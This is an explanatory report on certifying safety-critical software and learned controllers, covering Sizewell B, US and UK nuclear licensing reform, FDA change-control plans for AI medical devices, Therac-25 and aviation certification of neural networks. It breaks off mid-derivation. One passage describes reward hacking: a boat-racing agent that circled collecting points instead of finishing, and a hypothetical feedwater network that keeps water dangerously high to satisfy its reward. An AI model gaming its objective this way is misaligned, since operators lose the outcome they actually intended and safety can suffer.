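Britain had to work out how much to trust protection software when it licensed Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor that started up in 1995. Westinghouse supplied a computer-based primary protection system, which had to deal with every fault considered in the design. A secondary system, which did not use computers, covered only the faults that an energy minister called "less unlikely" in a written answer (Hansard, 1989). Each system had four channels and acted when two of them agreed.

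Illustrative figures show why the secondary system could be simpler. Suppose the primary system fails on one demand in a thousand. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, the reactor will face it without protection about once in ten million years, even with no backup. If a fault occurs every year, the primary system alone will fail to stop it about once in a thousand years, which is far too often. Adding a secondary system that fails on one demand in 10,000 brings that back to once in ten million years, provided the two systems fail independently.

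The dispute was about how reliable anyone could show the software to be. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until it had assessed the protection systems (Hansard, 1991). According to another ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted "excellence of production", an independent assessment of the design, and testing from the prototype onwards. Nuclear Electric extensively reviewed Westinghouse's code itself.

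Reliability researchers usually say that the original aim was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The evidence did not convince the assessors of that figure, and the final safety case claimed one in 1,000 and relied more on the secondary system.

Both figures were partly a matter of judgement. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) concluded that both systems met their reliability requirements. It also found that the common-cause failure rates the engineers had assigned to the systems, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability that could be claimed.

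The study group led by Littlewood concluded from such experience that a safety case should not depend on software being more than modestly reliable, because nobody can demonstrate more than that. Sizewell B could follow this rule because relays and other simple hardware were enough to detect its more common faults, but a function that only a computer can perform has no such fallback.

ONR still looks for two kinds of evidence about protection software. The 2008 edition of *Computer Based Safety Systems*, its guide for inspectors, calls them production excellence (how well the developers worked) and confidence building (independent checks of the result). ONR also considered both when it assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. The company seeking approval found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of its computer platform and planned work to address them. ONR accepted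 that a hardware-based secondary system gave adequate diversity.

### Changing a plant that already has a licence

Much new control equipment goes into plants that are already running. In the United States, operators screen such changes under section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR). An operator can make a change without asking the NRC first unless it alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria.

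Four of the criteria concern a "more than minimal" increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction of important equipment. Two more cover a new type of accident and a malfunction with a new kind of result. The last two apply when a change would affect a design limit for one of the barriers around the radioactive material, or would depart from the analysis methods in the plant's safety report. The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

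Suppose a plant has four steam generators, each with its own analogue feedwater controller, and the operator wants one computer to control all four. If an analogue controller fails, it affects one steam generator, but a software fault could cut off the water to all of them. If the safety report considered only the loss of feedwater to one generator, the change creates a malfunction with a result the report did not consider, and the operator needs a licence amendment. If the report already covers the loss of feedwater to all four, the operator must assess whether the change makes that loss more frequent, which is hard because software has no measured failure rate.

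The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen the screening. Operators could use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal, and could change some analysis methods without NRC review if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models. Both changes would leave more judgement to the operator, and the risk calculations would work best for equipment with a failure record.

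Small changes can add up over decades, and standards improve. British operators therefore carry out a periodic safety review, normally every ten years. The review covers the whole plant, including equipment that has not been modified. Operators compare the plant with modern standards, examine how it has aged, check whether the safety case still holds and identify reasonably practicable improvements.

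Instead of a ten-yearly review, the United States relies on continuous inspection, the screening of changes, and a review of ageing when an operator applies to extend its licence beyond the first 40 years. To require an upgrade to an existing plant, the NRC generally has to show that the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost, unless the plant needs the upgrade to be adequately safe.

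### Does nuclear regulation cost more than the risk warrants?

The British government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find out why nuclear projects were so slow and expensive. It reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build them and that regulation was central to the country's decline. The Taskforce argued that operators seldom challenge regulators because adding equipment usually seems easier than arguing. Inspectors then treat each plant's additions as good practice and expect them at the next plant.

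The Taskforce's most detailed example is the target for radiation doses to the public in normal operation. British safety policy treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5% per sievert. Dividing the acceptable risk by this rate gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR uses as its Basic Safety Objective. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

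Two of its case studies come from the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. In one, the designers added expensive filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In the other, inspectors questioned how high cranes would lift spent fuel, citing a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a plant of a different design. One suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original arrangement after considerable delay and expense.

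Defenders of the present system say that a Basic Safety Objective is not binding, because it only tells inspectors when to stop pressing for improvements. The filters suggest that designers still treat very small doses as worth removing, which supports the Taskforce's view of how people behave. But the Taskforce's case studies are selected examples, and it did not cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people would speak openly. One of the most striking costs it reports, £700 million for fish protection at Hinkley Point C, is unrelated to reactor safety. It is also much easier to show that a plant spends too much on reducing tiny routine doses than to show that it has one protection system too many, because the extra system helps only in accidents that almost never happen.

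The government accepted all 47 recommendations. One would let an operator reject a safety measure if its cost was disproportionate to its benefit, whereas the usual legal test now requires gross disproportion. ONR has already published new guidance on safety cases and says it can speed up decisions without lowering standards, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR expected to issue revised Safety Assessment Principles in December 2026. Progress elsewhere has been slower. An outside assessment found significant progress on only ten recommendations, according to Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026).

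The American reforms began in May 2025 with an executive order that required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The July 2026 proposal is the largest result so far. It would loosen the screening of changes and let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without requesting an exemption. The NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion. The proposal was still pending in October, when the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order. That rule lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

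The NRC has separately proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which is close to the British principle, and relying on fixed dose limits instead. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says the principle was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* (Frazin, 2026) gives the opposing argument that without the principle, doses could rise to the legal limits and the NRC could do nothing about it.

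Other critics worry more about who checks the work than about any one rule. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, argues that the reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence. In November, the NRC narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including reactor technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The agency says this puts the committee's expertise where it matters most, but it also means somebody has to recognise a design as novel or significant before the committee looks at it.

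## How do medical-device regulators approve software that will change after approval?

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes along with the device itself, whereas a nuclear operator has to screen each change to its control equipment as it comes up. Approving changes in advance suits learned software, because developers expect to retrain it as they collect more data. The value of that approval depends partly on how closely the FDA examined the original device.

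### Three classes and three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in class I, infusion pumps and most imaging software in class II, and pacemakers in class III. Many class I and some class II devices need no review before sale, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains. Most others reach the market by one of three routes.

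| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device, called the predicate |
| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, often with special controls written for the new type |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from scientific evidence about the device itself |

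A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and any differences in technology leave it as safe and effective, without raising different kinds of safety question. 510(k) clearance therefore rests on comparison with an earlier device rather than independent proof of safety, and *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that it does not require prospective testing on people. If the evidence for the predicate was weak, the evidence for its successors can be weak too. This matters for AI because 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices (96%) counted in FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* came through this route.

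The De Novo route can involve much closer scrutiny. Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, had no predicate. It analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from similar conditions. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the company tested the software on 300 past cases, of which 137 had scans detailed enough for the intended use. In those 137, it flagged 55% of the patients who had the disease (sensitivity) and did not flag 82% of those without it (specificity). A panel of five experts, who had no biopsy results and used stricter criteria than doctors do now, had a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%.

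The FDA objected to IMVARIA's targets, both of which favoured the software. The company had compared the software's sensitivity with that of the cautious experts, but its specificity with a fixed target of 80%. The agency still authorised Fibresolve because it saw a "small probable benefit" if specialists reviewed the results, and it required a follow-up study on modern scans.

### The Therac-25 and the rules for software

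The standard cautionary example of software in medical devices is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could kill the patient. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software.

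In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, which described two software faults. At a hospital in Texas, an operator who chose the wrong mode and corrected it within about eight seconds could leave the machine set up partly for one mode and partly for the other. In Washington State, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. The Therac-20, an earlier model, also had the first fault, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so its good record was little evidence that its software was safe. The manufacturer's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming faults and gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy.

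Two international standards now deal with these weaknesses. ISO 14971 covers risk management and requires the maker to list the hazards, estimate the severity and likelihood of each harm, add protection, judge the remaining risk and keep collecting information after sale. IEC 62304 covers the life of the software from planning to maintenance. It grades software from A to C by the harm it could contribute to, with class C covering death or serious injury, the opposite order to aviation. IMVARIA used IEC 62304 to check Fibresolve's software. Like DO-178C, the standard mainly requires a disciplined process and can't show that a trained model gives the right answers.

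### How a predetermined change control plan works

A maker normally needs a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily have that effect. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, exempts a change from this requirement if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already approved or cleared. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that such a plan should contain for AI, and the current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps the same three.

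One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters. The maker wants to retrain the model later for patients with a particular disorder, because it doesn't yet have enough data about them. Its plan would have these parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker sets out what will change, how well the new version should perform and how often updates will come. It also states whether a person or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, all within the device's intended use.
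- **Modification protocol.** This covers where the new data will come from, how the maker will keep test data separate from training data, how it will retrain the model, and which results the new version must achieve. It also covers how the maker will inform users and monitor the device afterwards. If a version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must not release that version.
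- **Impact assessment.** The maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA reviews the maker's plan for changes together with the device. The maker can then retrain, test and release the ventilator update without asking the FDA again, although it must document the work and update the labelling. If the maker cannot use the reference standard in its protocol (the agreed way of deciding the right answer) and substitutes another, it needs a new submission. The plan includes the change, but the maker has not followed the protocol. Selling the device with an unapproved deviation would generally be illegal, and the FDA could seize it.

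The FDA will consider plans in which software installs its own updates, and suggests limiting what those updates can change. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after approval, such continual learning is still uncommon in medicine, where makers generally lock their models after authorisation.

### One plan in use

IMVARIA added a change plan to Fibresolve through a 510(k) submission, with the original Fibresolve as the predicate. The FDA's clearance of 7 November 2025 allows a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung-function tests. According to the public summary, each kind of change is tested by statistical comparison with the previous version, to the standards of the original submission. The main risk listed for each is that clinical performance could worsen or generalise less well.

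The company has since used the plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at IMVARIA, describe a second version that adds a neural network, which also takes in age, sex and lung capacity. They ran both versions on the 300 cases from the original study. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, as the second version detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

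The update only had to be "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than ten percentage points. The measured difference in sensitivity was +3.6 points, and the update passed because the whole 95% confidence interval, from −1.2 to +9.1, was above −10. With an interval of similar width, an update that measured four points worse would also have passed. Several such declines in a row could substantially reduce sensitivity, so the FDA recommends comparing each update with the original device as well as the latest version. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that updates to Fibresolve must also meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity.

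The choice of cases is a weaker point. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA had already warned that results from them might not apply to modern equipment. If a company keeps testing updates on the same 300 cases, it may also gradually select models that happen to suit those cases.

Other regulators are taking up the idea. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on change plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The EU's AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a product meets legal requirements) after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

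### Clinical evidence and recalls

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 entries by September 2026, none using generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Evidence that these devices help patients is scarce, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found in August 2026. Most makers that run clinical studies measure accuracy, which is a sensible start for a diagnostic tool but doesn't show whether doctors treat patients better with it.

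*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers or regulators had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
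| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to be recalled, but this doesn't show that a study would have prevented the recalls. The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The existence of a study is also weak evidence of its quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found in 2025 that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a study had reported details of its design.

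Recall rates differed more clearly between software sold alone (2.1%) and software combined with hardware (12.1%), and the gap remained after adjustment. An infrastructure controller is more like the products with hardware, although some of their recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI.

Recalls also miss some kinds of failure. If a hospital buys new scanners, or its patients change, a model can slowly become less accurate without any event that someone would report. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this decline. A change plan can include monitoring for it, but the maker then has to collect data on outcomes itself.

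### A change plan for the feedwater network

The FDA already clears feedback controllers, such as software that reads a glucose monitor and adjusts an insulin pump, much as the feedwater network reads the water level and sets the flow. These controllers are usually conventional algorithms, but the comparison suggests that a change plan could cover a controller as well as a diagnostic tool.

Suppose the power station expects to retrain its network as the steam generators age. The description of modifications could allow new weights but no change to the five inputs, the single output or the permitted range of flow. Engineers would install each version by hand during a refuelling shutdown, and the network would never update itself. Adding an input, controlling a second valve or altering anything in the protection system would need separate approval.

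The modification protocol would specify the plant records and simulations used for retraining, and reserve other disturbances for testing, such as a failed pump, a drifting sensor and a sudden drop in turbine load. In every test, a new version would have to keep the water level within stated limits and trigger the protection system no more often than either the original network or the version it would replace. The plant could install the new version on one steam generator first, with a rule for when to go back to the old one. The impact assessment would then examine how any change in the network's failures would affect the plant's accident analysis, including the case where all the steam generators run the same faulty version.

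Testing a feedwater controller is harder than testing Fibresolve. IMVARIA could run a new model on old scans because the model's output doesn't alter the scan. The controller's output changes the next water level it measures, so old plant records can't show how the plant would have behaved under a different network. Engineers could have the new version calculate flows alongside the old one without moving the valve, but this has the same limitation. They would have to rely heavily on simulation, and if they used the simulator that trained the network, the simulator's errors would carry over into the tests. The regulator would therefore have to approve the simulator as part of the plan.

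A power station also has few copies of its controller. If the existing one causes an unplanned shutdown once in ten years, the operator would need about 30 years of reactor operation without such a shutdown to show with 95% confidence that a new version causes them no more often. A company with 1,000 insulin controllers in use accumulates 30 device-years in 11 days. The plant has plenty of data on routine performance, since it measures the water level every second, but little on the rare failures that matter most.

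Many medical devices also have a clinician between the software and the patient. The FDA accepted Fibresolve's many false alarms because specialists would weigh them against other evidence before treating anyone. Nobody can review the network's valve commands every second. Operators may notice the level drifting and take over, and the protection system limits the damage if they don't, but neither checks whether each command is right.

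## Which steps of certification fail when the controller is learned?

The feedwater network runs on a short program that multiplies, adds and compares numbers in a fixed order. Engineers could specify, review and test this program like any other, but the valve's behavior depends on the 4,609 weights, which the program reads in as data. Most conventional evidence is about the program, and little of it carries over to the weights.

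In 2019, the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, formed a joint working group on AI. The group had more than 500 members by the time *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) presented its work. In April 2021, the group published a Statement of Concerns, as SAE International's AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021). The statement concluded that existing standards were inadequate for AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

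SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the group, reduces the concerns to three gaps. Engineers build a learned model from data instead of their own knowledge of the problem, people can't directly understand the resulting design, and nobody can trace its details back to the system's purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the Statement, including gaps in the training data and the difficulty of fitting a model's statistical error rates into a conventional safety assessment.

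### Requirements, traces and reviews

The first steps of certification still work. In a hazard assessment, engineers work out what happens if the valve opens too far or closes too soon, and the answer is the same whether a formula or a neural network moves it. They can also write high-level requirements, for example that the water must return to its normal level within five minutes of a planned change in power.

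The designer would normally write low-level requirements next, such as how far to open the valve when the steam flow rises by a given amount, but training replaces that step. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) concludes that the "links are broken", because the designer can't derive requirements that describe the network directly or show that they cover the higher-level requirements. The weights are the low-level requirements. A tester can confirm that the program computes exactly the network in the design documents, but can't trace the weights back to the higher-level requirements.

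Neogi (2023), in a NASA presentation, lists as an open question whether the training data could serve as the missing specification. One difficulty is that if the data define correct behaviour, there is nothing to check the data against. If an operator habitually overfilled the steam generator and the plant records were used as training data, overfilling would count as correct. Some requirements therefore have to come from outside the data.

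Design review also loses most of its value. An engineer can explain why the stall guard's limit is 14 degrees rather than 15, but nobody can explain in the same way why a network's weight is 0.37. The FAA says weights are often "inscrutable to human review" and that analysts may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which they would need to do to assess its effects. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of the internal design as well as testing, and they judge that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present.

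### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is meant to reveal what the tests have missed, but it can't do this for learned behaviour. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

The network's only input, x, is how many centimetres the water is below its normal level, so x is negative when the water is too high. The output, u, is the change in feedwater flow in percentage points. The engineers want u to equal x, give or take three points, whenever x is between −30 and 30. There are three hidden units, and each applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

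h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

h₃ = ReLU(x − 20)

u = h₁ − h₂ − 5h₃

The program loops over three units. It calculates each unit's total, sets it to zero if it is negative, and then combines the three results. With x = 10, the first unit's total is positive and the second's is negative, so this one test runs every statement and covers both outcomes of the program's only decision. Because that decision has a single condition, the test also achieves MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C. The output is 10, as required.

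| x | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | u | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20.5 | 20.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 18 | 20.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 | −20 | 30 |

When the water is 30 centimetres too low, the network cuts the feedwater by 20 points. The code contains no mistake, and changing the weight of −5 to zero would fix the fault without altering the program.

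Researchers have proposed coverage measures designed for neural networks. Neuron coverage, which *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes as an adaptation of statement coverage, requires every hidden unit to be active in at least one test. Here, the tests at −10 and 20.5 meet this requirement, and the network passes both. Adding tests at 0 and 10 would cover every combination of active and inactive units that can occur, and the network would pass those too.

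*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) examines stricter measures, including versions of MC/DC in which each unit must independently affect the units in the next layer. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) questions how much such measures help, because nobody can assign a meaning to an individual unit. It also finds full MC/DC coverage trivial for networks using tanh, a smooth function without branches, but intractable for ReLU networks, partly because their units can be on or off in so many combinations. The feedwater network's 128 hidden units have, in principle, about 3 × 10³⁸ such combinations.

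An engineer could find the fault in the small network by plotting u against x. The feedwater network has five inputs, and testing every combination of 100 values for each would take ten billion runs. A computer can do that, but the values in between would go untested. No comparable search is possible for a camera image with a million pixels.

### Unintended functions and version control

Engineers cannot find and remove the part of a neural network that serves no requirement, as they can with conventional code, because the same weights produce both intended and unintended behaviour. Cofer (2023), of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes a network that steers an aircraft away from others. His team used a tool that searches mathematically for inputs that break a stated rule, and found that the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder when the two were at the minimum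 distance. The search found this fault because the engineers had thought of the rule, and it would have missed a fault that no rule covered.

Configuration control, which ensures that the approved version is the one in use, still works for a learned controller but has to cover more. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA expects developers to document how they produced each model, from the raw data through the training runs to the final weights. If the processor changes, developers also need to analyse which evidence still holds. They usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one, for example by rounding the weights, which can alter its output. A 2021 project by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean made it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion.

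All of this assumes that the network stops learning before it enters service. If it keeps learning in service, the FAA expects the assurance to cover the learning process.

### Is a frozen network ordinary software?

Some engineers reply that once training ends, a network can be treated like other software. The FAA's roadmap describes learned AI as consisting of "fixed and deterministic algorithms", which designers can assure before the algorithms enter service. The joint working group's 2025 presentation likewise states that a deployed model "is software", and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. An industry engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* would judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

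A frozen network on suitable hardware can give the same output every time it receives the same input, as the news service The Air Current notes, so engineers can repeat a test exactly or replay an accident. EUROCAE's page on the working group makes a common mistake when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI.

However, determinism does not justify conclusions about untested inputs. The three-unit network is deterministic, and it cuts the feedwater every time the water is 30 centimetres low. With conventional code, an engineer can see why a program that works at 10 centimetres should also work at 11, and where that reasoning stops applying. With a network, that inference needs separate evidence. Calling a model "correct" also requires a specification to compare it with. The working group's draft standard supplements determinism with learning assurance, meaning planned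 checks on the data and the training.

### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

Gabreau and colleagues use pedestrian detection as their example of a task that is hard to specify. People easily recognise a pedestrian, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels or laser reflections count as one. Developers collect labelled examples instead, and may leave out a kind of pedestrian without noticing.

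In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each switch it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. The design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Developers can add them once they know about the omission, but they can't show that they have left out nothing else.

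Engineers usually know what goal a controller should pursue, but have trouble expressing it as a reward. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a network they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and they had assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

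A feedwater reward could fail less obviously. If it penalizes a shutdown caused by low water far more than a water-level error of a few centimetres, the network could learn to keep the water permanently high, close to the level at which droplets reach the turbine. The steam would then be wetter than the engineers wanted, even though every number in the reward was as they intended. A simulator that did not model droplets would not show the problem.

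### Operating conditions become part of the specification

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. The three-unit network shows how it can cause harm. If the training data contained no case in which the water was more than 20 centimetres low, the third unit would be inactive in every example. Changing its weight from −5 would not affect the measured error, so ordinary training would leave the weight at its starting value. The network would appear to work perfectly until the water was more than 20 centimetres low.

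Shift can also occur while every measurement stays within its usual range. A power station often runs with high steam flow, and its feedwater is cold during startup, but the two rarely occur together unless the feedwater heaters fail. Conventional controllers can also perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, but engineers can calculate how from their formulas.

For this reason, regulators want developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which engineers have assessed it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has described a model's intended behaviour as its output inside this domain and its unintended behaviour as its output outside it. The domain is therefore part of the specification, because moving its boundary changes what the model is supposed to do. The definition is incomplete, though, because a model can behave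 wrongly inside its domain.

Experts usually write the domain early in a project. They can often give a range for each measurement, but find it much harder to describe which combinations are possible. In January 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center released a method for deriving the domain from recorded data, which Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe. Each recorded condition gets a score, αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls smoothly towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores from all the records:

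α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x))

For example, if two nearby records contribute 0.5 and 0.6, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Records with close neighbours influence a wider area than isolated ones. If engineers know that certain conditions are outside the domain, the method shrinks the influence of nearby records until those conditions score below the threshold.

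Christensen and colleagues tested the method on simplified versions of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, because they already knew their true domains. They used 622,110 recorded states for the version that advises pilots to climb or descend, and 385,925 for the version that advises turns. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But at a threshold meant to exclude only 10% of conditions like those on record, it recognised 59% of the valid test conditions for the first version and 46% for the second, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

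The method's errors are mostly on the cautious side, but it finds where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If the plant has often run in a dangerous condition, the domain will include that condition. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did not test the method under distribution shift. The method could help experts find combinations they had overlooked, or warn operators that a controller has entered unfamiliar conditions.

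### Three kinds of learned controller

Arguments about whether anyone can certify "AI" often mix up three different cases. The table shows what remains of each step of certification.

| Step | Small network replacing a known function | Network with no written reference behaviour | General-purpose language model as operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Survives | Survives | Survives if designers limit the available commands |
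| Complete requirements | The old function supplies them | High-level goals only | High-level goals only |
| Trace from requirement to implementation | Replaced by comparison with the old function | Reaches the data and training, but not the weights | Reaches the instructions, but not the model's behaviour |
| Human review of the design | Possible for the old function | Possible for the data, reward and tests | Possible for the instructions and permissions |
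| Code coverage | Says little about behaviour | Says little about behaviour | Says little about behaviour |
| Absence of unintended function | Checkable wherever the old function gives an answer | Tests cover only a sample | Tests cover a tiny sample of possible text |
| Configuration control | Survives | Survives, and extends to the data | Survives only with a fixed copy of the model |

ACAS X belongs in the first column. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables, but even a heavily reduced table takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) replaced simplified versions of the tables with small networks. Since each table gives the required answer for every situation it lists, they could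 check the networks against every entry. The best networks matched at least 97% of the entries. The researchers stored the errors in a smaller table, which overrides the network where it is wrong.

The combined system gives the listed answer every time. It takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for turns, and over ten times less than the one for climbs and descents. The guarantee does not cover situations between the listed ones, however, and the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. Matching a table also does not show that its advice is good, so the designers still have to validate the table.

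A system that recognises runway signs belongs in the second column, because no earlier function gives the right answer for every image. In a case study by Holzapfel and co-authors, the assurance level for such a system ranges from D to B depending on its use, so the hazard assessment still works even though the detailed requirements are missing. The feedwater network also belongs in that column, because its developers trained it by reinforcement learning. If they had trained the same 4,609-weight network to imitate the existing controller, they could have compared it with that controller directly, and it would have belonged in the first column, but they would have had little reason to expect it to perform better.

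A general-purpose language model acting as an operator would read alarms, procedures and messages, then choose what to do. Its developer trained it for many other purposes, usually on data the power company can't inspect. If the company uses it through an online service, the provider may change the model. The argument that a frozen network is deterministic is weaker here, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. The company could turn off the randomness, but it would still have no list of the texts the model might receive.

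The company would tell the model what to do in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that nobody has to show that such a document is complete, or that it defines when a task is finished and how to check the result. He proposes a framework for applying the discipline of DO-178C to the prompt. Better instructions would give reviewers something definite to test the model against, but they would not be evidence that the model follows them.

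## How much can testing and proof show about a learned controller?

Engineers who cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements can still run the network and count its failures, or analyse the weights mathematically. How much they can learn from counting failures depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### How long must a test last?

Suppose the feedwater network fails dangerously at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). A regulator who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r can ask for a test that a network with a rate of r or worse would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C gives the length of the test:

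t = −ln(1 − C) / r

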